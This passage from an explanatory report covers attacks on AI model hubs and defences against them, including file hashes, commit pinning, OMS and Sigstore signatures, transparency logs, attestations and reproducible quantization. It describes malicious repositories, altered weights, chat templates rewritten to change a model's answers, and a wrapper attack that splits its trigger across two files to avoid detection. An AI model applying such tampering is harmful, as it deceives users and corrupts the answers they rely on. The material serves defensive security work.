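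The other explanation is that altered weights have gone unnoticed. JFrog learned about the AI agent from its leaked keys, and Antipov reports that Pluto Security discovered the first wave of false Qwen2 models through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Someone who altered weights would not need to run a program on anyone's computer, so they would leave far fewer such traces. The first explanation probably accounts for much of the pattern, because ordinary malware is cheap and clearly profitable, but the recorded cases can't rule out the second.

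### What incident counts leave out

Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000, but that figure depends heavily on what Düzgün's search was able to find. ThreatRoundup reports that it examined 572,184 chat templates. If each came from a different repository, that would cover about 17% of the total, or less if some repositories had more than one. Many of the other repositories may have had no chat template, since models that classify images, for example, don't need one.

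Reading a template can also miss attacks. A command to download a program stands out, but an instruction to recommend one company's products whenever someone asks about insurance would look much like the instructions businesses routinely give their chatbots. Both Mir2k models would also have passed a search of templates alone a few days earlier, before the account holder rewrote their templates.

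The search covered only one day, and most malicious repositories don't stay online long. Hugging Face had removed the fake Privacy Filter more than six months before the search and the AI agent's 13 repositories two days before it. The attackers behind the Roblox pages carried out most of their campaign a few days after it. Very few malicious repositories can be online on a given day even if attackers upload new ones every week.

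Finding five malicious repositories suggests that about ten were online if the search catches half of them, or about a hundred if it catches one in twenty. Nobody has measured the share it catches. For altered weights, that share is essentially zero, so the search can't be used to estimate how many repositories contain them.

Other counts are too high because they include test models that researchers uploaded. In 2024 JFrog flagged about 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded, but most appeared to be harmless demonstrations (l33tdawg, 2024, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article). The researcher who analysed the two models from 2025 thought they also looked like a test of a new technique. Neither imitated a popular model, as an attacker looking for victims might have done. But both opened a connection that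 would have let a stranger control the user's computer, and JFrog's researchers say that people who upload demonstrations usually avoid doing real harm.

Which of these attacks was the largest also depends on what is counted. The Roblox campaign had the most pages, although many of them had nothing to do with models. The false Privacy Filter had the highest download count, which was almost certainly inflated. The clearest evidence of infected machines, covering nine computers, comes from the false Qwen2 models.

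## How file hashes and signatures work, and what they establish

In most of the recorded attacks, people ran files without checking them against anything from the genuine publisher. File hashes and signatures make such a check possible, but the user first needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash, or trustworthy information about the identity or key of whoever should have signed the file.

### Checking a model's hashes

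Suppose Northlab/Base has seven files: three weights files of just under 5 gigabytes each, an index of which weights are in which file, a configuration, a tokenizer and a chat template. To check them, a user would:

1. Get Northlab's list of file names and SHA-256 hashes for this release.
2. Confirm that the download contains every file on the list and no others.
3. Run a program that reads each file and computes its hash.
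4. Compare each result with the list, and reject the whole model if any value differs.

The second step is easy to skip, but an added file can do as much harm as an altered one, since some models load custom code from their own folder. The list should also cover only one release. If the user accepted any hash that Northlab had ever published, an attacker could combine an old tokenizer with new weights, and every file would pass the check.

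Hugging Face's command-line tool can hash a user's local files and compare them with the values on the hub. *hf_fetch_model/cache.rs*, part of a third-party download tool, does the same with the SHA-256 values that the hub keeps for large files. These checks detect a weights file that was damaged on the user's disk, but not one that was substituted on the hub, because the hub also supplies the reference values.

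The same applies to any list of hashes that arrives with the files, such as the checklist that the tool for downloading Llama from Meta fetches with the weights. A hash is evidence of origin only if the user got it from somewhere the attacker could not change, such as Northlab's website or the user's records of an earlier download.

### Pinning a commit

Pinning reuses a hash from an earlier download. A commit's identifier is a hash. Git computes it from the author, the date, the message, the previous commit's identifier, and a hash of the folder's listing. The listing contains the name and hash of every file.

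Git handles very large files badly, so in place of each weights file the repository stores a small pointer file, which contains the real file's size and SHA-256 hash. The identifier therefore depends on the weights through a chain of hashes:

commit identifier ← folder listing ← pointer file ← SHA-256 of the weights file

Changing one weight changes the hash of the weights file, and therefore the pointer file, the listing and the identifier. A 40-character identifier is enough to specify every byte of a 14-gigabyte model.

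Git usually computes these identifiers with SHA-1, an older method than SHA-256. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. But to defeat a pin, an attacker would have to match the hash of something that already exists, which nobody is known to have done.

How much a pin protects depends on who recomputes the hashes. A program that requests a certain commit from the hub and accepts whatever arrives is relying on the hub to send the right files. The pin still protects against someone who has stolen Northlab's account, since the thief can add commits but can't change what an old identifier refers to. But someone who controls the hub's storage could send different files, and to guard against that, the user's own computer has to hash what it receives.

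A good copy already on the user's disk gives no protection unless the program pins a version. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the library reuses its saved copy of a file only until the file changes and the program asks for the latest version.

On the first download, the user has no earlier hash to compare with. Someone who mistakes N0rthlab/Base for Northlab's repository and pins it will get the impostor's files every time. A pin also can't distinguish Northlab's version 1.1 update from a thief's version, because both identifiers would differ from the pinned one.

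### The OpenSSF format

A signature can help with updates, because a user who knows how Northlab signs can check version 1.1 as easily as version 1.0. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard signature format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one OMS signature covers a whole release.

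The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the paths and hashes into a list called a manifest. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, normally named model.sig, beside the model. It doesn't change the model's files, so existing software can still load them.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers inside that file. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. The next layer is an envelope that holds the statement and the signature. The outer layer, called a bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate.

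To verify the model, a program first checks the signature on the manifest, which shows who signed it. The program then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest's values, which shows whether these are the files the manifest lists.

Signing the manifest has advantages over signing each file. Red Hat points out that if each file is signed separately, users could combine files that the publisher never meant to go together. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a manifest also lets people check only the files they use. If a repository offers the same model in several formats, someone who needs the Safetensors version doesn't have to check the others.

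Red Hat also argues against signing a model as one large block, saying that a user would have to load all of it into memory to verify it. That seems overstated, since a program can hash a large file in pieces. A manifest does save work when the publisher changes only the configuration, because the publisher can reuse the old hashes of the weights and sign a new manifest.

Red Hat demonstrates the tool on IBM's Granite 3.2 by downloading the model from Hugging Face, signing it, and verifying it successfully. After Red Hat deletes the configuration file, verification fails, as it should.

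In the first verification, the signer is a placeholder, foo@example.com, not IBM. Verification succeeded because the command specified that address as the expected signer. Anyone can create a valid signature for someone else's model.

### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher who signs in the traditional way has to keep a private key secret for as long as people rely on it. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, set out the procedure. For a release engineer at Northlab, it would go like this:

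1. The engineer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a token that confirms the login.
2. The engineer's computer creates a new pair of keys, and signs the engineer's identity with the private key to prove that it has that key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and the proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the public key to the login and typically expires after 10 minutes.
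4. The computer signs the model's manifest with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which adds an entry and returns proof that it has done so.
6. The engineer publishes the certificate, signature and proof beside the model. Nobody needs the private key again.

The certificate expires within minutes, but users can still verify the signature years later. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the published certificate and log proof are enough for this. The log entry's timestamp lets a verifier confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

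A build system can also sign without a person logging in. The certificate then identifies an automated workflow by its address, such as a file in one of Northlab's GitHub repositories. This ties the signature to a procedure Northlab can review, but anyone who can alter the workflow can also sign with its identity.

A user who verifies a model has to supply the signer identity they expect and the login provider behind it, because only the user can decide whose models to trust. The provider matters because the account name "northlab" might belong to different people on different services. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) notes that signing works with default settings, but that for verification "there are no sensible defaults".

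IBM tells users who verify Granite to expect a signature from granite.preview@ibm.com, made through IBM's own login service. These instructions are on IBM's website, so an attacker who took over the Granite account on Hugging Face could not change them. But an impostor can list their own address in the model card of a look-alike model, and a user who copies the expected identity from that card will verify the impostor's signature.

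### What the public log adds

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the log to Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates. A 2011 break-in by hackers at DigiNotar, a certificate authority (a company that issues these certificates), led to its creation. Certificate Transparency lets a website's real owner find a false certificate, but it doesn't stop a certificate authority from issuing one.

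The proof that an entry is in the log relies on a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs. Take a log with eight entries, whose hashes are h₁ to h₈. The log's operator joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes the result to get h₁₂, does the same with the other pairs, and then pairs up the results until one value is left, the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator only has to supply h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The verifier computes:

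- h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. If the result equals the log's published root, the entry is in the tree. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes.

A valid proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the only one for that model. An insider who can log in as Northlab's release engineer can therefore sign altered weights and record the signature, and the log would then contain two entries for Northlab/Base, each with a valid proof. Google goes too far when it argues that the log makes it impossible to carry out "split-view" attacks, in which different users receive different versions of a model. So does Sigstore when it claims that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company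 had signed them.

The main benefit is that the insider can't easily hide the signature. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for entries under their own identity, and was developing a program to do this for them. If Northlab's staff saw an entry that none of them had made, they would know somebody had misused the login. The false signature would still verify, so they would have to warn users to reject it. If nobody at Northlab watched the log, the entry might go unnoticed for months.

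### Ordinary keys and certificates

OMS does not require Sigstore. A publisher can sign with a plain private key or with a certificate, and the manifest is the same in either case. The methods differ in what the publisher has to protect and what the user has to know:

| Method | What the publisher protects | What the user must know | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | A private key, for years | The publisher's public key | Sign secretly until users stop accepting the key |
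| Certificate | A private key, for the life of the certificate | Which certificate, or which issuer and name, to expect | Sign secretly until the certificate expires or its issuer withdraws it |
| Sigstore | A login or an automated workflow | The expected identity and its login provider | Sign while in control of the login, but leave an entry in the public log |

With a plain key, the signature file also contains the matching public key. Checking the signature against that copy alone would not expose an impostor, because the impostor's signature file contains the impostor's own public key, which matches the signature.

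A milder form of this problem affects models from NVIDIA's NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model and its signature from NGC, then fetch NVIDIA's certificate from an NGC address. Someone who controlled NGC completely could replace all three, so for a first-time user the check is only as trustworthy as the site. A user who had already saved the certificate is better protected, because a replacement model's signature would have to pass a check against that saved copy.

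NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the verification tool before installing it. An attacker could publish a look-alike, which would presumably approve everything.

The usual objection to traditional signing is that keys are hard to manage. Google doubts that the average developer wants to look after keys and replace stolen ones, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can use a leaked key to sign malicious files. Sigstore removes the need to look after a key, but attackers can still steal the developer's login. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, collected login cookies from the computers it infected. A company with a security team could instead keep its private key in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports, so that a thief can't simply copy it. For a student publishing one model, a well-protected login is probably safer than a key file on a laptop.

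Users also need to learn whose key or identity to expect. On a software-security mailing list, the developer Josefsson (2026) defended PGP, the older system that GPG implements. He conceded that PGP has always had trouble distributing public keys, but thought this might be because its users try to solve the problem, while the developers of newer signing systems have given up on it. This criticism partly applies to Sigstore. A Sigstore identity such as releases@northlab.com is easier to recognise than a long string of random characters, and it doesn't change with every new key. But the user still has to learn that this address, and not releases@northlab-models.com, is the right one.

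Another participant in the discussion was worried that Sigstore depends on a central log. Josefsson did not think this a major problem, because outside monitors can watch the log. Publishers who want a public log without relying on a login provider can use alternatives such as Sigsum, whose users manage their own keys and record each signature in a log. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention Sigsum but preferred Sigstore for its maturity, public log and flexibility over formats and keys.

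### One model, six failures

In January, a hypothetical company follows the link on northlab.com to Northlab/Base, pins the current version and records its hashes. According to the website, signatures should come from releases@northlab.com through Google's login. In June, an employee downloads the model again onto a new server. The table shows which checks would reveal a problem.

| What has gone wrong by June | Hash shown by the hub | Hash pinned in January | Signature checked against the expected identity |
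|---|---|---|---|
| A disk error has damaged the stored weights | Yes, if the hub computed the hash before the damage | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has taken over Northlab's hub account and replaced the weights | No, the hub has hashed the thief's file | Yes | Yes, if the thief can't also sign as Northlab |
| The employee has landed on the look-alike N0rthlab/Base | No | Yes, if the employee compares the two | Yes |
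| Northlab has given up its account and a stranger has reused the name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Northlab itself has released a model with a backdoor | No | Only that the files have changed since January | No |
| A thief has stolen both the hub account and the login for signing | No | Yes | No, though the log has a record |

The pinned hash works well here because the company had a good copy in January. A company that first hears of Northlab in June has no earlier hash to compare against. A genuine security fix from Northlab would also fail the comparison, so someone would have to decide whether to accept the new version. A signature from the expected address would be good evidence for accepting it.

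The signature column applies only if the employee insists on a signature. A thief who can't sign as Northlab could delete model.sig, and the page would then look like most other pages on the hub. A dishonest hub could do the same, although the Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model. The employee has to treat a missing signature as a failed check, which makes sense only if they know that Northlab signs everything it releases.

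The two kinds of theft also become one if Northlab signs with its hub login, because a thief who takes over the hub account can then sign as Northlab. The case in the second row of the table becomes the case in the last row. If Northlab uses a separate login for signing, the thief has to steal both.

A signature does not help in the fifth row, because Northlab did release the model and the check confirms that. The signature does make it hard for Northlab to deny responsibility later, which may make a publisher more careful.

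### Signed claims about training

A signature on a list of hashes shows who vouches for the files, but not how they made them. For that a publisher can issue an attestation, a signed statement about how someone produced a file. Coalition for Secure AI also uses the word for other signed claims, and sorts them into three categories. Northlab might sign statements such as these:

- The files of Northlab/Base have these hashes. (integrity)
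- Northlab made the model by running this program on these datasets. (provenance)
- The model scored 82% on this benchmark. (a property of the model)

In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that model signatures, build records and bills of materials can all take the form of in-toto statements. Like a signed model card, each statement has to be tied to the weights it describes. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean proposes that each statement name a single hash computed from the whole model. The statements could then travel with the model from the training cluster to Hugging Face and on to a company's servers.

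The usual format for build records comes from SLSA, a set of security levels for software builds. An early draft says a record should identify the build's outputs and list any known dependencies. The record does not capture the traffic between the build process and the platform that runs it, so the reader has to trust that platform, which the record names as the builder. For a training run, that would mean trusting that Northlab's cluster did not train the model on data missing from the record.

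A signature shows who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. Northlab could sign an attestation reporting a score of 82% without running the benchmark. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) identifies this gap in in-toto and Sigstore, which tie a released file to a build process but don't tie a reported number, such as a model's accuracy, to the computation that produced it.

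The signature therefore gives users no reason to believe the claim beyond their existing trust in Northlab. But the Coalition for Secure AI also allows other parties to sign statements about a model. An independent laboratory could run the benchmark and sign the result under its own name, so users could rely on the laboratory instead of Northlab.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model after training but before release, in which case a signature made at release would cover the altered files. It recommends one attestation when training ends and another at publication, so that anyone can check whether the hashes match.

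Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to make claims about training data easier to check. The developer would publish a short value, called a commitment, that fixes the full list of training data without revealing it. If a newspaper then asked whether the developer had trained on one of its articles, the developer could give a cryptographic proof that the article was or wasn't on the list. The proof would reveal nothing else about the data. An ordinary Merkle tree doesn't meet this requirement, because its proofs can leak information about other entries.

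Committing to a list of training data would stop a developer from changing the list after a complaint. It would not show that the list was complete, because a developer could train on an article and leave it out. A proof that an article is absent might also mean little if the training data contained a copy with one word changed.

A proof that training used the listed data would be much stronger. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, some methods require the developer to show the verifier the whole dataset. Others keep the data secret with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing why. But these proofs are either very large or very slow to produce, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of large models.

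### The case for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues make the fullest argument for signing models in a position paper they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also wrote the signing library they recommend.

The paper compares a model with ordinary software. Training data correspond to the outside components a program depends on, training code to source code, training to the build, and the finished weights to the program users install. Attackers have interfered at each of these points in software, and the paper lists similar cases for models, including one in which ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with a training run. Software developers have built defences such as signatures and public logs, while people who download models mostly have to trust the model card.

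Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that signing would help detect altered weights. They accept that technical measures can't reliably prevent malware, leaked tokens or deceptive names, which are long-standing security problems. But if publishers signed their releases and monitored the log, a thief who uploaded altered weights would either lack a valid signature or leave a public record. The paper concedes that a signature doesn't show what a model does or how its developer made it.

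The paper considers two objections. The first is that models have more urgent problems and their tools are still changing too fast to standardise. The paper replies that hubs should adopt signing themselves, so that nobody has to build it into fast-changing training software. The second objection is that any workable solution would add too much overhead. The paper answers this with timing measurements, which the next section covers.

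A model hub can sign every upload automatically, but an automatic signature shows little more than that someone logged in to the account. A stronger signature, which the publisher makes during training with a separate identity, has to be part of the publisher's own process.

Coalition for Secure AI expects organisations to adopt signing gradually, and describes three levels of maturity:

| Level | What the publisher signs | What a user of Northlab/Base could learn |
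|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files | Northlab released these files |
| 2. Chained signatures | The files, with links to the signed models and data they depend on | Which signed model Northlab says it started from |
| 3. Structured attestations | Detailed statements about training, tests and legal compliance | Whether the model meets the user's own rules, which software can check automatically |

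At the third level, a hospital's servers might refuse any model without a signed record of its training data. This makes a rule easier to enforce, but the hospital would still rely on whoever signed the record.

The second level would help with lineage if everyone in the chain takes part. If Northlab fine-tuned an unsigned model, the chain stops there. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that companies will often have suppliers at a lower level than their own and will have to settle for partial verification. A dishonest publisher can also leave out a link. For example, Northlab could copy a competitor's weights, discard the competitor's signature, and sign the files as its own original work.

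### Who signs and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the OpenSSF library on April 4, 2025. The format specification followed in June. Google called version 1.0 stable, but the package page for version 1.1.1, from October 2025, still classified the software as "Alpha", a label for early test versions. IBM also calls its signing experimental and warns that changes may break existing uses.

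NVIDIA was the first large catalogue owner to adopt the format. It has signed all the models it publishes on NGC since March 2025, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The badge shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but a user who wants to know whether Meta released the same weights has to trust NVIDIA or compare the files with Meta's.

It is less clear whether Kaggle has integrated the format. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the hubs that have, but then describes an experiment and a prototype. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the format, also wrote that Google was "now prototyping" it. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. Publishers don't have to do anything new, so this approach would probably raise the signing rate far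 more than asking them to install a tool.

OpenSSF is too optimistic in saying that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or an imitation. The prototype controls who may sign on behalf of an organisation, so a stranger couldn't sign as Meta. But an imitator with a similar account name could sign as that account and get the same "signed" status. The signature also depends on the uploader's Kaggle login, so it wouldn't stop someone who had stolen that login.

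Hugging Face hosts far more models, and the signing method it documents is still the GPG commit signature, which hardly anyone had used as of 2023. A publisher can also upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face as an ordinary file, but users then have to find the signature, install the verification tool and look up the signer's expected identity.

Hugging Face has put more visible effort into protecting accounts. According to its *Changelog* (2026), it introduced service accounts for organisations on its Enterprise plan in June 2026. These let a company give each automated program its own identity, with a token that permits only what that program needs. A stolen token would then do less damage, but visitors to the model's page get nothing new to verify. The hub also now accepts a workflow's identity in place of a stored token. Sigstore issues certificates for the same kind of identity, so a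 publisher who uploads this way could add a signature in the same run without storing a key.

A signature is useful only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) observes that some publishers sign their models, but users who want to enforce the check when a server downloads a model still have to do it by hand. Red Hat sells software with a component that can verify a model before a server loads it, which would remove the manual step for its customers.

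A hub could also verify signatures on users' behalf and show a badge on models that pass. That would suit most people, but anyone who relies on the badge alone loses a signature's protection against a compromised hub. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that users verify a model themselves after downloading it, and ideally again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files on their disk in between.

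Even a user who checks hashes and signatures may be verifying less than they think. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files and leave out chat templates. A signature on the original weights also no longer matches once someone quantizes them, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a "verifiability gap".

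## Tests of signing in practice, covering cost, coverage and converted files

Checking a model's signature requires hashing every file the signature covers, which for a large model can mean reading more than a hundred gigabytes. A company that starts new copies of the model every day may want to repeat the check each time, but people will be tempted to skip it if it is slow.

### Hashing on graphics processors

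Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of simple calculations at once. Signing tools usually hash the files on the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, before the weights reach the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights.

Ordinary hashing is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. The Sentry software splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once on the GPU, and combines the results in pairs until one value is left, as in Sigstore's log. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so the pairing takes about 20 rounds.

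Gan and Ghodsi compared how fast a workstation GPU, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, and a 64-core AMD CPU could hash models of 60 million to 1.6 billion weights. On the GPU, the fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times faster than the CPU. The gain was largest for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash method. With SHA-256 it was at most 30-fold, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that method. These ratios probably overstate the GPU's advantage, since the CPU hashed each model as one sequential stream and would have left most of its cores idle.

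Once Sentry had the hash, signing took about 9 milliseconds, so almost all the time needed to sign a model is spent hashing it.

Sentry's pairing method gives a different value from an ordinary hash of the same file, so a user can't compare its result with the SHA-256 value on a hub's page. The publisher would have to sign a hash made with the pairing method.

Sentry can also check training data as it arrives. Training programs shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary hash. Sentry instead hashes each item separately and adds the results, so the total is the same in any order. In a test on 50,000 small images, checking the data took 13% of processing time with Sentry, compared with 41% on the CPU.

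Hashing on the GPU also has a security benefit. If the CPU checks a file and the GPU loads it later, an attacker with access to the machine could alter the weights in between. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose preventing this with GPU hashing and Intel hardware that isolates the whole process. The hardware part of their design relies on a connection between protected CPUs and GPUs that was not yet available.

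Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, claim that their method cuts the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. They base this on general figures for memory speed, not timings of particular models, and their CPU estimates are slightly inconsistent. They estimate several minutes for a single 100-gigabyte model, but 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is about a minute per 100 gigabytes. *Sentry* is better evidence that GPUs speed up hashing, although its largest model was under 9 gigabytes.

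### Checks during download

A company may not need a GPU to make hashing cheap. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study, tested when a server should hash a model. The author used a rented machine with 32 gigabytes of memory and files the size of models with one, seven and 70 billion weights. These are the median times for the two larger sizes:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
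|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash each part as it arrives | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download everything, then hash it | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing afterwards added 53.4%, or nearly 20 minutes, for the largest file. About 18 of those minutes were spent reading the 140 gigabytes from disk again, because the file was too big to stay in memory.

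Someone who downloads a model and then runs a separate verification command therefore has to wait for a second pass over the files on disk. The study did not time the signature check itself, which may also involve contacting Sigstore's servers but doesn't take longer for a bigger model.

The overhead of checking signatures is therefore a weak reason to skip the check, but most serving software still skips it. The study looked at KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of servers. Kubernetes can refuse to start a container image that lacks an approved signature, because the request to start it can include the image's hash. But KServe usually downloads the model after Kubernetes has approved the request, from an address whose contents can change. The software that enforces the signature rules never receives the weights, so an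 operator who wants to verify them has to set up a separate check.

KServe also downloads the model again whenever it starts another copy of the service. If an attacker replaces the weights at noon, copies started after that will run the attacker's version, while earlier copies will still run the original.

A company can avoid this by packaging the model as a container image and specifying its hash. In the tests, a 140-gigabyte model packaged this way took 76 minutes to start for the first time, instead of 39. But each machine kept the image, so later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes when the model had to be downloaded again. A container image is therefore much faster for a busy service, as well as easier to verify.

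The study's author has proposed that KServe's own download program check models that stay as ordinary files. An operator would specify a hash, or a signer and the expected model and version. Without the version, an attacker could substitute an old release that has a known flaw but still has a valid signature.

In strict mode, the server would not start if verification failed for any reason, including a missing signature. An attacker who controls the storage could keep the service from starting by damaging a file, a risk the author accepts in exchange for the protection. A milder mode would start the server with a warning, which is useful while a company is adding signatures but doesn't stop an attack. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared.

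### Checks before loading

Loading a pickle file can run malicious code, so a hash check after loading is too late. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python library that checks a saved model before anything opens it. The median check time was 0.032 seconds for a 10-mebibyte file and 3.334 seconds for a one-gibibyte file (slightly more than a gigabyte). At that speed, checking a 14-gigabyte model would take about 43 seconds.

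Modelstamp also records the versions of the software libraries that the model depends on. A model can behave differently after someone updates a library, even though the hashes of its own files still match. In 14 controlled tests, Modelstamp reported changes to relevant libraries and ignored changes to unrelated ones. Dhekne designed the tests around Modelstamp's own rules, so they show that it works as intended but not how often it would miss a change that matters.

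Modelstamp can protect its records with a secret key shared by the person who saves the model and the person who checks it. Dhekne's tests confirmed that anyone who can check a record with this key can also forge one. A shared key may be fine within one company, but it can't show the public that Northlab released a model. Users of the library must also assume that the model was trustworthy when somebody first saved it.

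### Files outside the signature

A fast check still misses any file that the signature doesn't cover. An August 2026 experiment, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, demonstrates an attack through such files. The researchers left the weights alone and changed two small text files that people often distribute with a model: a wrapper script, which prepares the user's prompt and formats the model's answer, and a file of settings for the wrapper.

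The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker hides a harmless-looking piece of text, the marker, in the wrapper.
2. The attacker computes a hash of the wrapper, and a second hash of the marker that depends on a secret key. Both go into the settings file.
3. Each time the model answers, the wrapper computes the two values again.
4. If both match, the wrapper changes the answer, for example by adding a sentence. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

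The researchers also put the whole trigger in one of the files, which worked, but a person reading that file could easily find it. When the trigger is split between two files and disguised as hashes, neither file looks suspicious alone. The researchers ran the attack on 15 open and closed models, including some that process images. The attack doesn't depend on the model, because the wrapper makes the change after the model has finished.

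A signature covering only Northlab's weights would remain valid after an outsider changed the wrapper or settings. If Northlab had signed those files too, and the user verified the complete set, the check would fail and reveal the change. The OpenSSF format already allows all these files to be signed together.

Signing every file doesn't help if the attacker is the publisher. The attacker in this study is a developer who combines a good model with a bad wrapper and uploads the result. That developer could sign all the files, and a user who trusted the developer would see a valid signature. People also get wrappers from outside the model's repository, such as from GitHub or an example notebook, and a signature on the repository wouldn't cover those.

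The experiment makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is. The secret key isn't in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the computer that runs the wrapper, for instance as a system setting. An attacker who can only upload files to a hub has no obvious way to do that. The altered chat templates in the Mir2k and timdedid models needed no key, so they are a more practical example of the same weakness.

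### What determines a quantized file

Suppose Northlab signs every file in Northlab/Base and a stranger publishes a four-bit copy, which Northlab's signature can't cover. A suspicious user could repeat the conversion and check whether it produces the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 study, tested how often this is possible for files in the GGUF format.

The contents of a quantized file depend on five things:

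- **Source weights.** The converter starts from a full-precision copy of the model.
- **Recipe.** A model's weights are in hundreds of tables, called tensors, and the converter can store each at a different precision. A label such as "Q4_K_M" names a typical mixture.
- **Calibration data.** The converter may first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. The result is called an importance matrix.
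- **Other components.** These include the tokenizer and the chat template.
- **Build environment.** This covers the version of the conversion program, the type of processor, and the compiler and settings that turned the program's source code into something the computer could run.

It's easy to see why the first four matter. The build environment matters because of rounding.

The conversion program, usually llama.cpp, divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each block. It then replaces every weight with a small whole number that, multiplied by the scale, roughly gives the original weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7, which stands for 0.14. For many formats, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error. If there is an importance matrix, errors in important weights count for more.

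Sometimes two scales are almost equally good, and a tiny rounding difference determines which one is used. To calculate a × b + c, some computers round once at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088. Both ways of rounding are valid, but they can lead two computers to use different scales and so store different weights.

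The researchers converted one model with the same version of llama.cpp on an Apple computer and a Linux computer with a different type of processor. Repeating a conversion on the same computer always produced identical files, but the two computers produced different files for three of the four formats tested.

One compiler setting, which forces the program to round after each operation, made all four formats match. It had no measurable effect on quality in the one model the researchers checked. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not accepted a proposal to make the setting the default.

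### Zero of 198

The researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each and checked whether its header, model card and repository gave everything a stranger would need to rebuild it byte for byte.

None did. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the 198. This count is generous, because a model counted as having a source if its uploader declared a base model with public weights. If someone had fine-tuned that base model before converting it, the public weights would be the parent's, not the ones that were converted. Only 111 repositories had suitable calibration records and also offered the full-precision GGUF file themselves.

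No model card described the build environment used for the conversion. Nineteen gave the version of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler, processor type or rounding setting. The GGUF format has no standard field for this information, so a low score was almost inevitable.

The score of zero therefore measures what publishers disclose, not whether the files can be reproduced. A user can guess the missing details and try the conversion, and at least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt this way. If the result is identical, the user has the evidence they wanted. If it differs, the user can't tell whether the converter tampered with the model or merely used another compiler.

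### Rebuilding eight files

To find out which details were missing, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Alibaba's Qwen models, all published by bartowski. Bartowski had supplied the full-precision files, the importance matrices and the version of llama.cpp, which is more than most publishers supply.

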